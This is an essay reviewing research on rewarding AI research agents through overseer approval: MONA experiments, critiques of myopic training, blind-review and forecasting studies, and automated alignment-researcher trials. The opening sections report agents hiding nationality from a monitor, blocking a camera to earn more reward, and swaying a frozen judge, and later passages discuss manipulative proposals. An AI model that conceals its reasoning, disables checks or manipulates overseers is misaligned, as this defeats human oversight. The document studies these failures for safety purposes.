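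The agent with ordinary training beat this limit with almost no penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, so nationality was evidently influencing its decisions through summaries that seemed not to mention it. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and the change had no effect on it. The monitor may have contributed little to either result, because the ordinary agent still concealed its use of nationality in one experiment where the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

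In the third task, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Every box earned a point, so an agent that first blocked the camera could push in two boxes for two points. Approval came from the expected future reward of an agent that did the task as intended. An agent that optimised one step at a time did not learn to block the camera, whereas agents with longer horizons did.

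The team repeated the grid comparison with neural networks, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the team's published data. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. MONA also stopped the hacking in an agent that was already hacking every time when training began. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

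These are clean comparisons, but the two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and approval in the grid came from a solution the researchers already knew was right. None of the three experiments tested whether an overseer can recognise a valuable research direction. They are more informative about a narrower danger, that a research agent will make an early choice, such as a dataset or a baseline, because it will make the later results look better.

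### Noisy approval and approval from outcomes

Real overseers do not already know the right solution. To imitate this, the researchers added random errors to the approval in the grid. With larger errors, the one-step agent failed more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. But even with large errors, agents performed well without hacking at some horizon. The longest safe horizon depended on the hack. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, agents could look further ahead before they began to hack.

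An overseer of research could not easily find such a horizon, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a research agent's hack would take. The researchers could find one in the grid because they knew what hacking looked like there and could count how often it happened at each setting.

The random errors also averaged zero, so they favoured no particular kind of action, but Bowkis and colleagues expect human errors in judging research to be systematic. If a committee consistently underrates theory, further training will not remove the bias, and the agent will learn to propose less theory.

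In the loan task, hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues tried to make approval more objective by basing it on results. They had a frozen model, one that training did not change, make the decision from each summary, and they used that decision's score as approval for the summary. The agent had no reason to cooperate with its own later self, but it learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen model, and nationality affected the decisions again. The researchers concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when somebody carries it out.

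This failure is relevant to the credit-assignment methods that use a language model to simulate what would have happened without a given decision. Such simulations may help analyse past choices, but if they also determine an agent's reward, the agent can learn to influence them.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from most to least safe. They do not apply these methods to choices of research direction, so the applications here to the detector, the test suite and the theory are inferences.

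In the safest method, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves, and approve an action if it would help them do so. An overseer would approve the theory project only if they could see how the laboratory's own staff could turn a theory into something useful. This keeps the agent's plans understandable to humans, but it excludes any project that only the agent would know how to finish.

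In a less restrictive method, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent carries on with the work. This resembles the usual review of a research proposal, where reviewers need not be able to do the project themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect this method to be the right choice in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than making and executing one. They used it in their main comparisons.

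An overseer who knows too little to make the prediction could delegate it to a research team or to a prediction market, where people bet on results. For the three projects, a market might forecast how many other laboratories will use each product after two years. Forecasters may predict better than the overseer, but they have reason to predict whatever the market pays out on. In the loan task, traders might notice the concealed nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer might then reward a hack that nobody had explained to them. Traders who knew that the detector had an unfair advantage on the usual benchmark would likewise bid up its price. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* suggests "research outcome forecasters", which would carry the same risk if they learned to predict benchmark scores.

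The other three methods use outcomes. Overseers could finish the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and base approval on the result. For example, the laboratory's staff might run a one-month pilot of each project and reward the agent according to how well its proposal did. This rules out hacks that the staff would almost never carry out. But an agent could still gain by writing proposals that nudge the staff towards flattering data or an easy measure, much as the loan agent swayed the frozen model.

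If the agent runs the pilots itself in a simulated laboratory, its incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. The only remaining protection is that it cannot learn to exploit anything the simulation leaves out, such as the habits of real reviewers. In the extreme case, the agent completes the six-month project in reality and the overseer computes approval from the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

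This ordering is awkward for choices of direction because pilots and simulations can give some evidence of the payoff of a project that the overseer would otherwise reject, but they also let the agent earn approval by influencing the results. One compromise would be to keep results out of the agent's reward but let the overseer learn from them. A commenter on the blog post *MONA* suggested a version of this, in which a strong model advises a weaker but trusted one. The strong model is rewarded when the weaker model approves of its advice, and the weaker model may learn over time which ideas work. The weaker model would presumably come to favour whatever scores well, so some of the incentive to hack might return, but more slowly.

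Farquhar and colleagues left it to later work to measure how safety changes along this range. Heath began that work by replacing the exact approval in the grid with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

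The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so we can't tell from this result whether learned approval is safe or just too weak to teach the agent anything.

### Persuasion, step size and Move 37

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the agent could write a program that just looked up the expected answers to its tests. In research, the obvious single-step hack is a proposal that is more persuasive than the project deserves. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain an action before the overseer rates it, but note that this can make single-step hacking more likely. A research proposal is mostly explanation. Byrnes predicted in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*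 that such training would gradually make explanations more elaborate, then manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors could not check them.

The paper recommends using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it can act on. A six-month project may contain thousands of steps. If the overseer treats the whole project as one step and rewards the finished product, training will reinforce everything the agent did along the way, including anything that made the product look better than it was. A commenter on *MONA* argued similarly that a person's approval is easier to hack when it covers the result of several weeks' work than when it covers a single step.

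The overseer could instead divide the project into weekly decisions and rate each one in advance. Farquhar and colleagues also describe an intermediate scheme, in which the agent optimises its rewards over the next M steps and relies on approval for everything after that. A laboratory might use it to let an agent learn from this week's experiments without rewarding it for the project's final score. The scheme loses some of MONA's protection, and the researchers warn that its effects are hard to predict.

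Neither arrangement makes it easier to choose between the detector, the test suite and the theory. Shorter steps limit what an agent can do between ratings, but the overseer still needs just as much foresight to rate the proposal.

MONA's main drawback is that a good action earns no extra reward if the overseer can't see why it is good. The standard example is Move 37 in the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

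In Go that would be purely a disadvantage, because the rules define exactly what winning is, but research has no such rules. If an agent pursues a baffling direction and gets a high score, the direction may be excellent or the score may be wrong, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagined an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator in a certain way and gives an inscrutable physics argument for it. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

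Relying on approval given before the outcome is known could forgo a lot of value when choosing research directions, because some very valuable projects look unpromising to almost everyone beforehand. Refusing such a project also produces no evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

How much this matters depends on how bad an undetected hack would be. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for then-current systems and advised developers to improve their monitoring first, except where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable.

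### Objections to myopic training

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo as a critic of myopic optimisation. In 2020, he argued that predicting consequences is much harder than observing them. AlphaGo's designers needed only a rule for who had won. He thought the program would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move. It is also easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after somebody has tried it.

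This objection is strong for tasks with quick results, but weaker for research directions. Ngo himself accepted that when plans run for years or decades, waiting for results takes too long and feedback must involve predictions. He also thought his arguments applied less to agents that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. An overseer choosing between three projects has to predict their value whether or not anyone trains an agent on the prediction. Studies of blind review have measured how accurately experts can do this.

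Ngo's second argument is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be any approval function. If the agent receives the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, then M is the optimal Q-function for R. A myopic agent trained on M and an ordinary agent trained on R will therefore end up, in the ideal case, choosing the same actions. Ngo concluded that myopic training does not in itself prevent dangerous long-term behaviour.

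The mathematics is right, but it assumes that the approval function has already been written down. Defenders of approval reply that people make different mistakes when they rate actions than when they specify rewards. In one boat-racing game, for example, an agent earned a high score by driving in circles. The designers hadn't foreseen this when they set the scoring, but a person rating the boat's actions would hardly have approved of it. As Ngo noted, the equivalence also assumes that the agent cannot influence the training process, but an agent that proposes research to human overseers could influence them.

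He therefore also considered manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book would contain pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph properly, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, it will include the propaganda, which may sway the overseer into rewarding the plan. A vague prediction will not sway the overseer, but it may not be enough to train a capable agent.

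The loan experiment supports part of this argument. Hacking returned when approval came from carrying the task through to a decision, because the agent learned to influence that decision, but not when approval came from a narrow rating of the summary. The MONA agent still made about the best decisions possible without using nationality, so doing well on that task did not require detailed prediction. Ngo could fairly reply that a two-step task with a simple second step requires little foresight, while a research programme requires a great deal.

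Short-sighted training may also fail to produce a short-sighted agent. Byrnes expects a capable agent to anticipate the long-term effects of its actions, because this helps it predict what the auditors will think. It may then come to care about some of those effects for their own sake. Training will strengthen the agent's preferences while they agree with the auditors' ratings, and by the time the two diverge, it may be too late to correct them. Farquhar and colleagues accept the basic point. MONA removes a reason that training gives an agent to hack over several steps, but not reasons that come from elsewhere.

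Byrnes also thinks that an auditor will usually know too little about a project to rate its steps. He imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes to ask a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. This might be an excellent idea, but to reward it properly the auditor would have to recognise which of a thousand or a million similar-looking questions advances the design. To do that, the auditor might need to repeat much of the project.

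This seems less serious for choices of direction than for e-mails, because a laboratory makes few such choices and can spend weeks on each. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a rating could come from a tournament or even an entire research project. But if every rating takes that much work, the laboratory will have few of them to train on, and approval will lose much of its advantage over waiting for results.

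The objection most relevant to research concerns actions taken to gain information. Byrnes argues that the process of figuring things out is hard for outsiders to follow, so auditors will have trouble recognising the value of a step that mainly yields information. Non-myopic approval can in principle include that value, because better information improves future prospects, but the overseer would have to estimate how likely the work is to succeed, what the laboratory would do with either answer, and whether the agent would stop if the answer were no. The MONA experiments do not test this, because none of the three tasks required the agent to investigate anything before it acted.

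## Blind review studies: ideas judged before and after they are carried out

When an overseer rates a research proposal before anyone has done the work, the rating is a forecast. Non-myopic approval trains an agent on such forecasts, and funding committees use them to decide how to spend money, so the quality of both is limited by how well the approver can predict results.

One way to measure foresight is to have experts score a set of proposals, carry out all of them, and ask experts who don't know the early scores to judge the results. The correlation r between early and late scores can be used to estimate how much an overseer gains by picking the highest-rated proposal. Suppose there are ten proposals, whose eventual values average 20 units with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the ten will be worth about 35 units on average, 15 more than the average proposal. If ratings and values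 both follow a bell curve, the overseer gains on average a fraction r of those 15 units. The pick is then worth about 35 units with perfect foresight, 28 with a correlation of 0.5, and 20 with a correlation of zero, the same as choosing at random.

### Forty-three projects

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, used this design to compare people's research ideas with a language model's. They took the ideas from their earlier study, in which experts had rated ideas in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Researchers had written some of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. All the ideas were about prompting, meaning better ways of instructing a language model.

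Forty-three researchers each named topics they knew and received a random idea from those topics, without learning its source. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

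| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The early score for effectiveness was a prediction, and the late score was a judgement of the experimental results. On the later review form, 6 meant noticeable improvements on some tests, 5 meant mixed results, and 3 meant performance mostly on a par with existing methods. The experts had expected the AI ideas to bring noticeable improvements, but the results scored below 5 on average.

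Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four measures, a drop Si and colleagues call the ideation–execution gap. The difference between the two groups' final scores is much less certain. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, human ideas did significantly better on everything except novelty. But the four or five reviews of a project all depend on how well that project happened to go, so it is fairer to count each idea once, and then none of the final differences is significant. The study is good evidence that experts overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse. Still, an overseer who had funded the AI ideas for their higher predicted effectiveness would have gained nothing from that choice.

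Differences in execution probably explain little of the gap. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and for code quality. Participants spent longer on human ideas (113 hours, compared with 94 for AI ideas), which may have helped those projects a little. In six AI projects, they also used an automatic evaluation instead of the proposed study with human raters, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

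### How well early scores picked out individual ideas

Experts apparently did not foresee how individual human ideas would turn out, even though the average scores of those ideas hardly changed, apart from the overall score. The correlation between predicted and actual effectiveness was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For the overall score it was 0.16 and −0.09, and for novelty it was slightly negative in both groups. The correlations were strongest for excitement, at 0.21 for human ideas and −0.32 for AI ideas, so the AI ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to do worse. In the example of the ten proposals, a correlation of 0.17 would raise the expected value of the overseer's choice from 20 units to less than 23.

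These estimates are very imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Each score also averages the opinions of a few reviewers who often disagree, and this noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero. The study makes it unlikely that experts had excellent foresight, at least for ideas of this kind, but they may have had moderate foresight.

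### Why it matters that low-scoring ideas were run too

Participants worked on their assigned ideas whatever the early scores, which avoids the selective labels problem and keeps the full range of scores in the comparison. A committee that sees results only for the proposals it approves may misjudge its own foresight. Suppose its ratings have a true correlation of 0.5 with results, but it funds only the top fifth of proposals. Ratings vary little among the funded projects, so the correlation there falls to about 0.26. The committee might then conclude that its ratings are nearly useless, although they did a fair job of keeping out poor proposals.

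Selection may still affect the results, because only 43 of the 66 people who began the task finished it. Si and colleagues ended one project because the idea was too vague, and they attribute the other departures to personal reasons. If people were quicker to give up on poor ideas, the study will have missed some of the worst ones. Only one researcher tried each idea, and only once, so an idea's score after being carried out also reflects that researcher's skill and luck.

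### What a proposal does not show

The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before execution, many reviewers assumed the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", but added that the method might well fail without anyone learning anything from it.

Reviewers of the finished projects looked at the results and also noticed problems that early reviewers had rarely mentioned, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures of success, high computing costs, and methods that would not carry over to other problems. For example, an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was little better than a basic prompt for empathy. Another, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had excited early reviewers partly because native speakers would judge its outputs.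 The participant replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation.

An overseer could have caught some of these faults without running an experiment, by estimating the cost of hiring native speakers or checking that a dataset named in a proposal exists, which in one AI idea it did not. A checklist of such questions might narrow the gap, but it would not reveal whether an affordable, well-designed experiment will show an improvement. That was the main thing the late reviewers knew that the early ones didn't.

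A proposal's score can also easily rise without any new evidence about whether the idea works. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Micah Zhang (2026) had a small language model generate research ideas, expand them into fuller proposals, and score them. Expansion raised the average score from 3.9 to 6.4, although nobody had run an experiment. "Execution-aware" in the title means that a proposal specifies details such as datasets and baselines, and Zhang does not claim that a good score predicts success.

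Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of the same ideas. A judge that read only the final texts preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. Nobody tested the rewrites, so some may have been better. But researchers often revise an idea because an experiment has gone badly, and a judge that sees only the final text can't give them credit for that.

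### How far the result extends

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations behind current models, so newer systems may produce ideas whose ratings drop less after they are carried out. The reviewers' poor predictions depend less on the model, because they were also poor for human ideas. But all the ideas were about prompting, where it is usually easy to try something and hard to predict whether it will help. Experts might predict better in a field with more established theory.

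The projects were also short, because Si and colleagues had asked for ideas that could be finished within three months. This excludes most work whose value takes years to appear. Even the scores given after the projects were carried out were opinions about a four-page paper, not measurements of what the work was eventually worth. The study therefore compares one forecast with a better-informed one, and probably understates how hard it is to predict the value of a long research direction.

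### Forecasting which of two ideas will win

If experts forecast poorly, a model trained on the results of past research might do better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from conference papers and removed the results from their descriptions. They counted the method that had won on more benchmarks as the better one. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to pick the better method, let it search older papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included a method published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Under the both-orders rule that Tong and colleagues used, the trained system was right 77 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent without the training, and other leading models of the time did little better.

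The researchers also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 experts, five for each topic. Their majority vote was right on 48.9 per cent of the pairs, compared with 64.4 per cent for the model. The difference was only seven pairs, so the size of the model's advantage is uncertain. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a careful committee would, but they had to answer only once, while the model had to be right with the two ideas presented in either order. Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers raised the human score only to 60 per cent.

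The experts sided with the majority on their topic 75 per cent of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 per cent of the time, so the experts seem to have had little common view of which ideas would work, and a larger panel might not have helped much.

The test most relevant to an overseer used unpublished work. Wen and colleagues paired new ideas with the methods they were meant to improve on and obtained 33 pairs with clear winners. The ideas apparently came from the same project as Si and colleagues' study, and researchers had spent about 103 hours carrying out each one. The model picked the winner in 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6 per cent). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8 per cent of the time. Always picking the existing method might also have done well if most of the new ideas failed. The result is encouraging but weak evidence for using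 such a model to approve projects.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) obtained similar accuracy with a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They determined which idea in each pair was better from scores on public leaderboards, which rank methods on a given benchmark. The trained model was right on 77.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. On leaderboards outside language processing, however, every model scored below 50 per cent when a pair counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both orders of presentation. Random answers would score 25 per cent under this rule, so the models had learned something, but tossing a coin once per pair and choosing the same idea in both orders would score 50 per cent.

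All of these ideas were already published. Leaderboards also compare results from different papers, which Wen and colleagues avoided because the experimental conditions may differ. The explanations given with the forecasts were not always meaningful. One version of the model learned to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. An overseer who relied on such a forecaster might get a worthless explanation even when the answer was fairly accurate.

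### Forecasts of experiments nobody had run

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested whether current models could forecast the results of new ideas. Three language models proposed 288 changes to working solutions for eight past machine-learning competitions, implemented them and trained the resulting systems. Five models had to forecast how much each change would alter the score, given the idea, the existing code and the proposed edit. The study compared these forecasts with the measured change in score.

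Claude Opus 5.5 made the best forecasts. They had the right direction 82 per cent of the time, and their correlation with the results was 0.7 (an R² of 0.49). By the reasoning used for the ten proposals, choosing the idea it rated highest would capture roughly 70 per cent of the gain from choosing the best one. The figure would be 62 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 36 per cent for Kimi K3, the weakest model. The models did not tend to favour their own ideas. But accuracy varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another, so an overseer facing a new kind of problem would not know how accurate the forecasts were likely to be.

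Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When the true improvement was 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically forecast about 1.2. But an overseer sees the forecast first and has to estimate the result from it. The same fitted figures imply that when Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8. An overseer should therefore lower the model's optimistic forecasts slightly, even though the model underestimates the largest improvements.

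This is much stronger evidence of foresight than the correlations for human reviewers, but the tasks were easier to forecast. In half of the cases, the researchers asked for changes that would worsen the score, so the outcomes varied more than they would among serious proposals, and a wider range tends to raise the correlation. The competitions were also public, and the models' training data probably included information about what works in them. Most importantly, each idea was a single modification with a score available soon after training. The forecasts are much more like an overseer's judgement of the next improvement to the detector than a choice between the detector and the theory.

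### Judges trained on citations, prestige and taste

Some researchers train models to judge an idea's quality more broadly instead of predicting an experimental score. These models can assess theoretical work, but what they learn depends on how quality is defined in their training data.

Tong and colleagues trained their models on citations. Their best trained judge picked the more cited paper in 82.7 per cent of pairs on the main test, but GPT-5.4 managed 81.6 per cent without special training. These papers all dated from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-5.4's training data may have shown which ones had become famous. The judges in *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) were trained on the prestige of the journals that had published social-science papers. They were given only a summary of each paper, 120 to 150 words long, that left out the results. The journals' editors did see the results, so the judges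 were trained to predict decisions that depended partly on information they lacked.

*TIGER* (2026) describes a judge trained on a single researcher's preferences. Before the judge scores a new idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language so that persuasive wording alone does not earn a higher reward. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help if the researcher's taste is poor, because the judge's standard is what the researcher likes.

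Other work judges research ideas by whether the field later pursued them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the literature on a topic up to a cutoff date and checked whether later papers pursued the models' ideas. Across 624 tests, the older Qwen2.5 models did better than GPT-4.1. They also made broader forecasts, which are presumably easier to match, although the researchers could not tell how much this contributed. By this measure, an excellent idea that everyone neglected would count as a failure. An overseer who followed such a forecaster would tend to approve work that other laboratories were going to do anyway.

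In Liu, Tao and colleagues' *IdeaScientist* (2026), an agent earned part of its training reward by proposing something close to what human researchers later published. The team removed the measured results from those papers, so the reward did not depend on how well the published method had worked. The final scores for novelty and quality came from Qwen3.6-27B, the model the team had built the agent on, though they also checked their measures with other judges and by hand. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) likewise reports gains as judged by other language models. None of these scores came from carrying out the new ideas, and the same was true for the ideas that Tong and colleagues' model proposed. The ideation–execution gap could therefore be as large as it was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

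### Selecting ideas by running them

Where experiments take few enough resources, an overseer can test ideas instead of forecasting their results. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns written ideas into code, runs the code, and returns a benchmark score, which served as the ground truth for each idea. Language models proposed 50 or 80 new ideas per round, some of them variations on earlier successes and others deliberately different.

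In ten rounds, this search improved a method for training a small model in mathematics, raising the model's accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the best student solution in a Stanford course (68.8 per cent). It also cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but human experts had reached 2.1 minutes. On the second task, three rounds of search with GPT-5 did clearly better than having it generate the same number of ideas without seeing earlier results. But GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet soon stopped finding improvements, and only Claude 4.5 Opus kept making progress.

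Running an idea does not always test it fairly. On the mathematics task, 84 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas produced a valid result when the same model implemented them, compared with 42 per cent when GPT-5 did. An overseer who saw only the failures might blame the ideas rather than the implementation. Scores can also make an idea look better than it is. During development, some of the generated changes repeatedly gave the language model access to the text it was supposed to predict, and the researchers fixed the evaluation code to prevent this.

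Selecting ideas by their results also requires a reliable score soon after each run. The training-time experiments took 25 minutes each, so the system could try hundreds of ideas that no reviewer would have approved individually. It could compare many versions of the detector the same way, but six months of work on the theory might produce nothing it could score.

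## Direct comparisons: running several directions and scoring each

Automated researchers, i.e. AI agents that do research with little human help, can test whole directions as well as single ideas. A laboratory can therefore run directions it would once have dropped because each would have occupied people for months. Comparing them still requires an outcome-graded task, i.e. a research task whose results can be scored quickly with a fixed measure. Of the three projects, only the detector could qualify, and only if a good benchmark exists.

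### Nine directions on one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong language model on labels from a weaker one, so that the strong model became more accurate than the weak one. The weak model had labelled which of two chat replies people would prefer, sometimes wrongly. Humans face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

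The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score).

The ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a strong model that reaches 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. A team of nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of roughly $18,000. The humans worked far fewer hours and only adjusted existing methods, so the result doesn't show that the agents were better researchers hour for hour. But the cost came to about $2,000 per agent, which is a low price for finding out what a direction yields.

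Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or reweighting the training data. They shared findings and code through a forum. A second team of nine received no directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the undirected agents quickly settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times as high as the humans, or a little below 0.69.

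To measure this loss of diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the entropy of the agents' current ideas:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of agents working in family k. H is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family and 3.2 bits if each works in a different one. Among the undirected agents it soon collapsed, largely towards self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed agents stayed diverse.

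The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. An overseer who had to approve directions in advance might have refused those. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might therefore compensate for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. That seems right where experiments require few resources and the score reliably identifies good ideas.

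It is less clear how far the score could be trusted. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which had been used to develop it. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to extract a usable signal from the larger model. Anthropic calls the method they tried the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, so the top-scoring method may never have been tested on the production system.

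### Thirty human ideas and thirty free choices

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked whether agents do better when an experienced human chooses where they start. (Another version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.) They recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. These researchers spent up to eight hours on each of 30 proposals for reducing seven known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

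Each run used a team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, which worked for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

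In 30 runs, the whole team of agents started from one human idea, which they had to implement faithfully and try to improve but could drop after a fair trial. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed similarly. By the reasoning used for track records, 30 runs of each kind give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 times the standard deviation between runs, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

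Chen and colleagues also tested whether a team gains from several human ideas at once. On jailbreaks, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven with one shared idea, and seven in which each of the five agents had a different idea. The three groups' average scores stayed within one another's margins of error, and the unguided teams finished highest. The teams with five ideas began with more variety, at 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all three groups were near 0.4 bits.

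The agents' best methods also beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, which the agents did constantly. The study is therefore stronger evidence about who should choose the starting point than about who has better ideas.

### Why assigned directions helped in one study only

The results disagree partly because the designs differ. In April, every agent had a different direction, whereas in August's main comparison all five agents in a team had the same one, which was unlikely to make the team more diverse. Only the jailbreak experiment with five ideas per team resembles the April comparison, and it covered just one failure.

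The newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, also converged. In August, 98 per cent of methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 per cent of methods for reducing power seeking trained it to prefer one answer over another. Claude Opus 4.8 may still have been better at getting good results from one family of methods, but nobody ran both models on the same problem.

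The tasks probably matter more, since convergence hurts results only if the agents converge on the wrong thing. Researchers had already published remedies for the August failures, so the family that agents settled on was often reasonable. The undirected agents in April settled on self-training and ended well behind the team that looked elsewhere.

Before each run in August, four other agents surveyed published methods, and every team read the survey, including the teams with no assigned human idea. Chen and colleagues point out that the experiment therefore doesn't test whether human ideas help. In a separate test on sycophancy, in which agents had no internet access, those with a survey closed 29.4 per cent of the gap, compared with 20.7 per cent for those without one. Each figure came from one run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these two figures do.

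Another possibility is that vague directions work better than specific ideas. During development of the April study, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This worked much worse than vague directions, because the ideas clustered around a few themes and many that sounded principled didn't work. A fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing also hurt results, because agents could no longer run a quick experiment first to check a doubtful assumption. The human ideas in the August study were also specific, but the agents could abandon them, which may be why they did no obvious harm. This explanation fits both studies, but the development runs were small and nobody has compared vague and specific human directions on the same task.

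Chance may also have contributed. The April comparison had one team of each kind, and the agents in a team shared their findings, so it was closer to comparing two cases than eighteen. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started eight identical agents on the same programming-contest problem, and the final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The gaps persisted after much more computing. In a simpler test on logic puzzles, the spread between runs was greatest when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver. If the same is true of research, scores will be least repeatable on problems at the edge of an agent's ability, which are often the ones worth researching.

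Together, the two studies give weak evidence that assigned directions can help, and somewhat better evidence that they are unnecessary when the literature already points to good methods.

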